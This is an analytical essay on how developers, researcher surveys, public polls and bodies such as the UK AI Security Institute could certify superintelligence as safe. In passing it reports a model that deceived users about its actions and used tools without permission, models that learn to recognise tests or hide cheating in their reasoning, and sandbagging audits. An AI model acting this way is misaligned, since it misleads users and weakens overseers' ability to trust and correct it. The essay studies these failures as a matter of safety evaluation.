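David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In an essay covered by People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he argued that the company was moving from launch to launch too fast to take proper care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

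The clearest example of the latter is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools even when that might be unsafe.

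This is better evidence of a working safety process than any guideline, because OpenAI acted on the results at a commercial cost. The newer model was worse on both counts, so a certifier could not assume that alignment improves steadily or that a model will behave as well as its predecessor.

In the passages that thezvi quotes, Jain named the faults but gave no scores. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the decision was, or whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better model. Even passing the tests would not have proved the model safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that employees' use of an earlier model had revealed failures that its pre-release evaluations missed.

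OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base, which is reasonable but creates another problem for certifiers. Suppose a developer keeps producing unsafe versions, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing the tests. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one has passed. A certifier who saw only the successful version would overestimate the evidence for its safety, so the safety case should include the number of failed attempts.

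### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes broader assessments of its models. It began in October 2025 with a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

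Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which sets the company's rules for managing its own risks, made Risk Reports a regular requirement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the new policy's fundamental principle is flexibility. Flexibility lets Anthropic respond to new evidence, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to say that the company has broken a rule.

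The section on sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) resembles a safety case. One numbered claim covers what to expect of the models before testing them, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard it is to produce a subtly misaligned model. Another covers the alignment assessment, including the finding that the models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own. Because the claims are separate, a critic can accept the test results but reject, for example, the inference from earlier models.

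The evidence is harder to check than the reasoning because much of it is confidential. Before publishing its second report in August, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, one of its own models, access to much of the company's internal messages, confidential documents and source code, and asked it to review the section on misalignment. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the review took 24 minutes. The model judged the section honest but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. That passage cited a mechanism for excluding certain data, but the mechanism had repeatedly failed to exclude a collection of alignment research.

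Such failures could matter because a model trained on descriptions of alignment tests may learn to recognise the tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but the review is a weak form of the argument from deference. If Anthropic's models were misaligned, Mythos 5 would be a poor judge of whether Anthropic had described the problem correctly.

Anthropic has made outside review possible but has not always used it. In April, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one as of the August report, thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summed up METR's verdict as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low. These judgments are compatible, because METR may have other grounds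 for thinking the risk is low. But a certifier would also need the method to be sound, since the same method might give the wrong answer for a more dangerous model.

The August report also described a safeguard failure that went unnoticed for 11 months. Filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons were off on the platforms where some 50,000 contractors rated the models' answers, and about 133 million exchanges went through unfiltered. Another Claude model rechecked them and flagged 1,197. All but 62 of those came from Anthropic's employees or deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly malicious use.

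Anthropic had sincerely relied on misuse filters that were not working everywhere. It later raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible" and said that similar undiscovered problems had become more likely. Although these filters address misuse rather than alignment, a safety case for alignment could fail in the same way.

Anthropic also rates misalignment risk in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the newer Opus 5.5. It is encouraging that a company will publish a less favourable rating for a newer product. But a certifier cannot tell from the words alone whether the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold, and two companies could both write "low" and mean very different things.

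### Problems that leaders cannot see

Better documentation might even do harm, as the computer engineer Wei Dai argued in November 2025 in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may well deploy it while an illegible one remains. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce existential risk, or even increases it.

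Suppose researchers will solve a legible problem in ten years and an illegible one in eight. Leaders wait for the legible problem to be solved before deploying the system, so both are solved by then. If extra funding lets researchers solve the legible problem in six years, leaders will deploy the system two years before the illegible one is solved, so the additional research makes the outcome worse.

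Readers of Wei Dai's post asked for concrete examples, and he later listed some in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. They include the possibility that AI helps attackers more than defenders and the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking proper care. Many of the others are philosophical. A model that breaks into another company's servers is more legible, because people need little explanation to see that it is a problem.

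Wei Dai's argument assumes that leaders would delay deployment until the problems they can see are solved. Competition might push them to deploy anyway. Solving a visible problem would then make the system safer without bringing deployment forward. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for this assumption. An enforced ban would make it more plausible, since developers could not legally go ahead until they had satisfied the certifier.

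Another commenter partly disagrees with Wei Dai about the mechanism, worrying less that progress on legible problems creates false confidence and more that the methods used make illegible problems worse. For example, a developer could penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. The visible problem would disappear, but the model might only have learned to stop mentioning cheating. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to prevent this by hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model.

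Wei Dai's conclusion seems too strong for research that helps with both kinds of problem. Better ways of examining a model's internals, for instance, might solve a known fault and reveal an unknown one. But he does identify a weakness in safety cases. A developer can answer every question the certifier asks and still have an unsafe system because nobody asked the right one. The Statement's requirement for broad scientific consensus offers some protection, as long as that consensus includes the scientists who worry about obscure problems.

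He doubts that anyone can make all these problems legible to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort. He mentions one hope, that future AI advisers will understand the problems. Relying on those advisers is again deference, and it requires AI systems to be good at philosophy. He considers making them so a neglected and largely illegible problem itself.

### Making claims checkable

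Developers could do four things to make their safety claims easier for outsiders to check:

- Register predictions in advance. Before training a model, the developer would give an outside body its expected test results and the results that would make it stop. Otherwise, it could choose the most flattering tests afterwards or move a threshold that the model had failed to meet.
- Give critics access. People who doubt the claim should be able to choose their own tests, examine the confidential evidence and publish what they find. Anthropic has moved in this direction by letting METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.
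- Publish negative results. These should include abandoned versions, methods that did not work, and attempts at misbehaviour that safeguards blocked. The developer should also say how many runs or conversations it examined, so that outsiders can calculate a rate.
- Replicate the result on another developer's models. A training method might work only because of some peculiarity in its inventor's data. A competitor would have every reason to look for such a flaw, but the inventor would first have to reveal the method, which it may prefer to keep secret for commercial reasons.

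## Surveys of researchers and of the public

Even if developers shared all their evidence with outsiders, someone would still have to find out whether scientists agreed about it and whether the public accepted the risk. Pollsters have asked both groups many questions about AI. But in the main surveys, they have not asked researchers the question the Statement raises, whether developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.

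### What AI researchers have said

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists earlier rounds of 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. One version of a question in the 2023 round asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who received that version gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

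The fourth round took place in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. They received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

The doubling overstates how much opinion changed. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. Because people tend to give round numbers, a small change of opinion can move the median a long way.

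These figures also combine the chance that someone builds superintelligence with the chance of disaster if they do, and a certifier needs to know the second. One researcher might answer 10% because she is sure that someone will build it and thinks it has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. Another might give the same answer because he sees only a 20% chance that anyone builds it, but a 50% chance of disaster if they do. His estimate of the danger from building it is five times hers. A successful ban would make the problem worse, because researchers who expected it to hold would lower their answers, and a certifier could mistake their confidence in the ban for confidence in alignment.

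The survey questions closest to alignment are about Stuart Russell's argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports answers on whether the argument identifies an important problem. Almost all the questions stayed the same in later rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2022 and 2023 rounds included the question about importance, along with questions about how valuable and how hard it is to work on the problem. But agreement that a problem is important or hard does not show whether anyone has solved it. If AI Impacts also asked in each round how much of the problem remained, the answers could at least show whether opinion was changing.

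Researchers come closest to a consensus on the need for more safety work. In 2016, 47% of those surveyed wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% in a similar survey, and in the latest AI Impacts survey 72% wanted more safety research. Researchers agree much less about how fast AI should develop. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

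Opinion may have changed since 2024. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted the most advanced AI development to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. With only 103 respondents, each figure could be off by almost ten percentage points by chance.

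### Forecasts and expert reports

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a panel that comes closer to the right question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts on the panel make new forecasts at regular intervals. The institute also puts questions to the public and to superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction.

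For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median forecasts up to 2100 were 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The 10% forecast assumes that such systems exist, so it does not depend on whether the experts expect anyone to build them. The question does not specify how developers would train and guard the systems, and a takeover that killed few people would not count.

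The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which some governments might treat as a ready-made certifier, is a summary of existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, not a survey. A large group of experts wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, and its disclaimer warns that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. It therefore cannot establish what share of experts would call a system safe. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), its contributors agreed that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees of safety, but continued to disagree about capabilities, risks and remedies.

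A certifier running a survey would have to name the system, the training method and the safeguards. It would then ask whether the method would make the system safe and controllable if the developer followed it, and whether the developer will follow it, given the competition and the rules in force. Both questions are needed because a respondent may think the method would work but doubt that the developer will follow it.

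### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid being switched off or to acquire resources. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps in Field's results, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

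People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so experts' concern may come before their understanding of the arguments rather than result from it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also reports a 2023 result that is hard to reconcile with Field's. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The two surveys measured different things, since someone can know a technical term without having thought much about the subject. Still, a certifier could not assume that teaching experts the terms would bring them into agreement.

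Long discussion may not resolve disagreements about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, after discussing it, the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If the risk had to be below 1%, the sceptics' estimate would meet that standard and the concerned group's would not.

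*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, so past accuracy does not show which group to trust. No one can have a record of predicting what superintelligence does, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of general AI.

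### How other fields measure agreement

In 2013, John Cook and colleagues examined 11,944 climate paper abstracts and found that 97% of those that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. About two thirds took no position. That share would probably be even larger for alignment papers, because most researchers test one method on current models and have no reason to judge superintelligence. Counting papers would also give companies that publish many of them more weight than a lone critic.

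The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence. It does not count papers or hold a vote. Rating alignment research this way would help with the danger, described by Bowkis and colleagues, that researchers sincerely agree because they share the same mistake. Governments could see from a rating of "high agreement, limited evidence" that researchers agreed without much evidence. The panel's terms for probability would be less useful. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, so a superintelligence that was virtually certain to be safe could still have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

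To improve expert opinion before measuring it, the Delphi method has experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study that took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophes included losses of over $100 billion and grave damage to democracy or privacy, as well as more than a million deaths, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction. The experts still disagreed about priorities after three rounds, and only 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, in their top three.

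The anonymity of Delphi rounds protects junior researchers who disagree with famous ones, which would be valuable in a field this small. But people may also move towards the group's answer simply because it is the group's answer. A certifier who used Delphi rounds should publish the first answers along with the last, and ask everyone who changed their mind which argument persuaded them.

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, proposes much larger and simpler surveys. In a June 2023 trial, he and his colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate the single statement that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. A local colleague sent each invitation, and 34% replied. The survey is fast enough to repeat every year, and Vickers treats agreement of at least 95% as a sign that a claim will last. The method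 works best for established facts that scientists from many fields have come across. A chemist who agreed that alignment was solved would mostly be trusting alignment researchers, so surveying thousands of chemists would add little evidence.

A low response rate would be a serious problem for any of these surveys. If 10% of invited researchers replied and 95% of them called a system safe, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%. Grace's team has good reasons to think the bias in its 2023 survey was small, because the invitation did not mention risk and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. But people invited to a survey on whether to lift the ban would know its subject, and both sides would urge their supporters to take part.

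Some experts would refuse on principle to take part in an official survey. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to join the AI Impacts survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which also reports objections that the survey's framing favoured existential risk. Both supporters and critics of the ban should approve an official survey's questions before it begins.

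### One hundred experts and a 2% limit

Even if every expert answered, the certifier would still have to decide what counts as consensus. Suppose a government will lift the ban if the risk of catastrophe is below 2%, and it surveys 100 experts. Sixty put the risk at 1%, thirty at 5% and ten at 30%. Most of the experts are below the threshold, but the mean estimate is 5.1%.

The system passes if the limit applies to the median estimate, which is 1%, but fails if it applies to the mean, which is (60 × 1% + 30 × 5% + 10 × 30%) / 100 = 5.1%. It also fails under a rule that at least 90% of experts must put the risk below the limit, because only 60% do.

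Now suppose that new experiments persuade the thirty experts in the middle to lower their estimates to 1%:

| Rule | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Median below 2% | 1%: passes | 1%: passes |
| Mean below 2% | 5.1%: fails | 3.9%: fails |
| At least 90% of experts below 2% | 60%: fails | 90%: passes |

The experiments did not change the median. The mean fell but stayed above the limit because of the ten most worried experts, whose estimate would have to drop from 30% to below 11% for the system to pass. This gap between median and mean is realistic. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, so only the median would have met a limit of 15%.

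Each rule has a weakness. The median can meet the limit even when 49 of 100 experts expect disaster, which nobody would call a broad consensus. The mean reflects their alarm, but a single expert can manipulate it. If one who believed the risk was 1% wrote 100% instead, the mean would rise by almost one percentage point, about half of the government's limit. The 90% rule is harder to manipulate and closest to the ordinary meaning of "broad consensus", but it doesn't measure how worried the remaining 10% are or why. A government that used it should also require a public answer to the minority's reasons, since one of them might have found a flaw that everyone else missed.

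The experts must also understand the number in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would later say that a rapid scenario best matched the world of 2030. The average answer was 23%, and the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after criticism, as comments on *Introducing LEAP* explain. A certifier who asked whether *other* experts would accept a system could make the same mistake, because each expert might doubt that the system was safe but expect everyone else to approve it.

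### Who counts as an expert

People who work for the developers have seen unreleased models and confidential test results, so excluding them would remove some of the best-informed experts. Existing surveys already leave out some of them unintentionally. AI Impacts finds its respondents through academic publications, and frontier companies publish less than they used to. In the Delphi study, only 9 of the 227 experts whose employer is known worked for a frontier AI company, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

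But employees may have shares that would rise sharply in value if the ban ended, which makes their warnings more credible than their reassurances. Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He had no obvious commercial reason to say so. If he announced in 2035 that Anthropic had solved the problem, the company would stand to gain a great deal, so a certifier would want confirmation from someone else.

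Independent experts have ties of their own. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the nonprofits that worry about existential risk as a small world. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Even honest people tend to make the same mistakes when they read the same papers and attend the same meetings. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *r*, their mean is as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) experts whose errors are uncorrelated. For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five.

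Independent outsiders can also lack the evidence they need. In November 2026, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying competitors could use it. Other scientists could hardly reach a consensus on whether the conclusion was right without seeing that data.

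One solution is to count the groups separately. Suppose a panel has 300 employees of AI developers, who all call a system safe, and 100 independent experts, of whom 60 agree. Overall, 90% of the panel calls the system safe, but only 60% of the independent experts do. A rule that required 90% in each group would keep the ban in place. The certifier would also need to give the independent experts the same confidential evidence as the employees, because otherwise their doubts might only reflect what they had not seen.

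Certifiers might also ask AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Their agreement with researchers is weak independent evidence because they learned from human writing, including coverage of these surveys. It would be even weaker if the same developers wanted permission to build a superintelligence.

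### The poll published with the Statement

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults for its launch poll. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. These figures add up to 142%, so they cannot all come from one question that allowed only one answer.

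In the same announcement, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who endorsed the status quo from 100%, which counts everyone else as an opponent of the race, including people with no opinion and people who would be content with ordinary safety rules. The poll is good evidence that few Americans like the status quo, but Tegmark's figure exaggerates how many have made up their minds about superintelligence.

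The 64% is also evidence about support for starting the ban rather than ending it. People who never want superintelligence and people who would welcome it as soon as scientists think it safe can both agree that developers should not build it before then. To measure the second condition, pollsters would have to ask what people would accept once the first had been met: "If most independent experts agreed that this system was safe and controllable, should the company be allowed to build it?" If 30 of the 64 percentage points came from people who would still say no, winning public support after a scientific consensus would be much harder than the headline figure suggests.

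### Polls in other countries

Other polls also find widespread fear of AI. YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Another 2025 YouGov poll, for ControlAI, found that 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. In September 2026, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down, and 65% wanted American companies to pace development even if China did not agree to do the same.

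Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI are sparse in most countries. China is one of them, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require its consent. Chinese respondents tend to be more positive about AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and liking today's products is a poor guide to opinions on superintelligence. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of Americans who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, even though most Americans thought that AI might destroy humanity.

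### How wording and knowledge change answers

Pollsters can produce a large majority by combining several answers. The 83% who want to regulate *or* slow AI may include people who would be satisfied with warning labels. Surveys of researchers also combine answers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in one survey favoured slowing *or* stopping frontier development. Those who favour slowing it might vote differently from those who favour stopping it on almost any proposal.

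Risk estimates can also depend on the answer format. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled being surprised by how much the public's estimates changed when the survey asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. Many people who write 1% may only mean "very unlikely". If the ban were to be lifted once the public thought the risk was below 1%, the decision could therefore depend on which format the survey used.

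The wording of a question also affects experts' answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every *occupation*, they put the even chance at 2098.

It is hard to predict how the public would respond to better information. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. This suggests that people might become more favourable as they learn more, though experts choose their careers partly because they like the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public said 35%, which suggests that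 learning more might instead make people more worried.

The public also expects slower progress than experts do. Experts chose 2030, and the public 2037, as the year when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Some poll respondents may tolerate superintelligence because they expect it to arrive after they die. Their answers could change quickly if a company applied for permission to build it next year.

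### What deliberation adds

Citizens' assemblies and juries try to find out what people think after they have studied a question. Organisers choose the members by lot so that they resemble the population, give them balanced evidence and time to question experts, and then ask for recommendations.

Choosing the assembly's members by lot is essential because people who volunteer to discuss AI risk are unrepresentative of the public. Before one public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. An assembly of such volunteers would probably refuse permission whatever evidence it heard, and an assembly of technology enthusiasts might grant permission whatever it heard.

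In 2019, the UK Information Commissioner's Office had two citizens' juries, with 36 members in all, consider whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. The juries put accuracy first for medical diagnosis but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. An ordinary poll could easily have missed this distinction. In 2023, the 11 members of the People's Panel on AI followed discussions around the British government's AI Safety Summit and called for a global governing body that would include citizens. None of these groups considered whether anyone should build superintelligence, and 11 people cannot represent a country. But the juries' work suggests that the public could help write a safety specification of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, by deciding which risks are worth taking for which benefits.

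### Ways to measure buy-in

Polls are cheap enough for a government to repeat, so they can show whether support lasts. A sensible rule might require a two-thirds majority in several polls over two years, with questions that both sides had approved. One favorable poll during a burst of enthusiasm for a new medicine would not be enough. The weakness of polls is that respondents bear no responsibility for the result and may have thought about the question for only 20 seconds.

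Assemblies solve that problem only for their members, and other people may distrust a decision by 100 strangers. A legislature has clear authority and can take detailed advice. But voters choose representatives mainly for reasons unrelated to the ban, and AI companies can lobby a few hundred legislators much more easily than millions of citizens. Congress could lift an American ban even if most Americans wanted to keep it.

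A referendum gives everyone a say on the question itself, but a narrow win would be weak evidence of strong buy-in. If 60% of eligible voters took part and 55% of those voted yes, only 33% of the electorate would have approved. A government could require yes votes from a minimum share of the whole electorate, but then people who stayed home would in effect be voting to keep the ban. AI companies could also outspend their opponents during the campaign.

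Combining methods would remove some of these weaknesses. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion for any reason, and 66% of voters in a referendum the following year chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had time to work through the details, and the referendum gave the change its authority. But most voters could draw on their own experience of abortion or that of somebody they knew. Voters on superintelligence would depend almost entirely on experts, so the quality of their consent would depend on how honestly the scientific condition had been judged.

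### Whose public counts

If a superintelligence in California could kill people in Kenya, a vote of Californians or Americans would give Kenyans no say. Expert panels also underrepresent Africans. Of the 211 Delphi study members whose region is known, 79% came from North America or Europe and only two from Africa.

A worldwide majority vote would treat every person equally but could override whole countries. Suppose support for lifting the ban is 80% in a country of 1.4 billion people, 40% in one of 340 million and 45% in one of 70 million. Across all three, 71% of people are in favour, but majorities in two of the countries are opposed. If each country had to agree separately, the country of 70 million could block a decision that 1.3 billion people supported, and an autocrat could do so in his public's name without ever having consulted them.

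The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would avoid the problem by leaving the decision to the American and Chinese governments, which represent about a fifth of humanity. A more inclusive arrangement could require both majorities in the countries that host the developers and approval by a global assembly chosen by lot. If the assembly had 1,000 members allocated by population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. Neither government has an obvious reason to give such an assembly a veto, but without one, most of the people exposed to the risk would have no say in whether to accept it.

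## Who could certify that the conditions are met

Surveys and votes produce numbers, but someone would still have to declare those numbers good enough. The closest any official body has come to such a declaration may be a negative one, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the British government published on 30 November 2026. The letter is by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI models.

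The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, they also wrote that no known method fully ensures that a model always acts as its developers intend.

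De Zoete and Burnikell called themselves "highly uncertain" about their forecast that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A government with a tripwire would have to decide whether to act on that forecast, whereas a default ban would stay in force without such a decision.

The letter draws on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The directors acknowledge that many of the figures are the developers' internal estimates. They also report that each developer decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its limits. A certifier in the same position would depend on the companies it was judging.

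### The main candidates

A certifier would need access to unreleased systems and confidential evidence, as well as the expertise to judge them. It should be independent of anyone who gains from a particular answer, and it needs the power to refuse permission. Rival states would also have to believe it. The main candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to refuse | Credibility with rival states |
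|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Good, but voluntary | High | Medium | None | Medium |
| Its US counterpart | Voluntary | Medium | Low | None | Low |
| International scientific panels | Mostly published research | High, but broad | High | None | Fairly high |
| Evaluators inside companies | Very good, on the company's terms | High | Low to medium | None | Low |
| Advisory board in the Sanders-Casar bill | Through a new department | Unknown | Unknown | None | Low |
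| Treaty council led by the US and China | Through inspectors | Borrowed from a technical body | Low | Full | High for its two members |

The only candidate with full power to refuse is the treaty council, whose members have the most to gain from the technology.

### National institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has a longer record than most candidates. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it has evaluated advanced models since November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the institute's original mission, argued that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require very sensitive knowledge. Without that knowledge, a university panel could not easily judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work.

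By February 2026, AISI had tested 22 anonymised models, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. In 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards or get them to perform illicit tasks, its testers found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and they could get around every model's safeguards. This is good evidence that AISI can find failures, but no evidence that it would recognise a safe system, because it has not yet tested a model whose safeguards held. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, which AISI ran, also showed that skilled auditors can mistake normal models for sandbagging ones.

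The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked to be a certifier. It wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a particular model as safe. This policy is sensible for a body that tests models for a few weeks before release, since a company could use any endorsement in its advertising. But a default ban would become permanent if its certifier were never willing to confirm that the conditions had been met.

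The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot say no either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) states that AISI does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, only to help the industry improve its standards. AISI plans to propose voluntary standards for monitoring, transparency and risk management.

AISI also depends on companies for access. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release. If access is voluntary, a developer can withhold whichever model most needs testing. Even testing before release may come too late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. A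 ban on development would need a certifier who sees the plans before training starts.

Companies do not routinely report much of what that certifier would want to know. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems direct, or how much of the improvement in AI systems comes from their own ideas. Governments could pass a law requiring these figures long before anyone applied to lift a ban, and it would not have to decide anything about safety.

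LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece by a signatory of an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, proposes making AISI the regulator that enforces such a ban. Parliament could then give AISI a right of access and the power to refuse. But companies now share information with AISI partly because it helps them and cannot stop them, and they might tell a regulator only what the law required.

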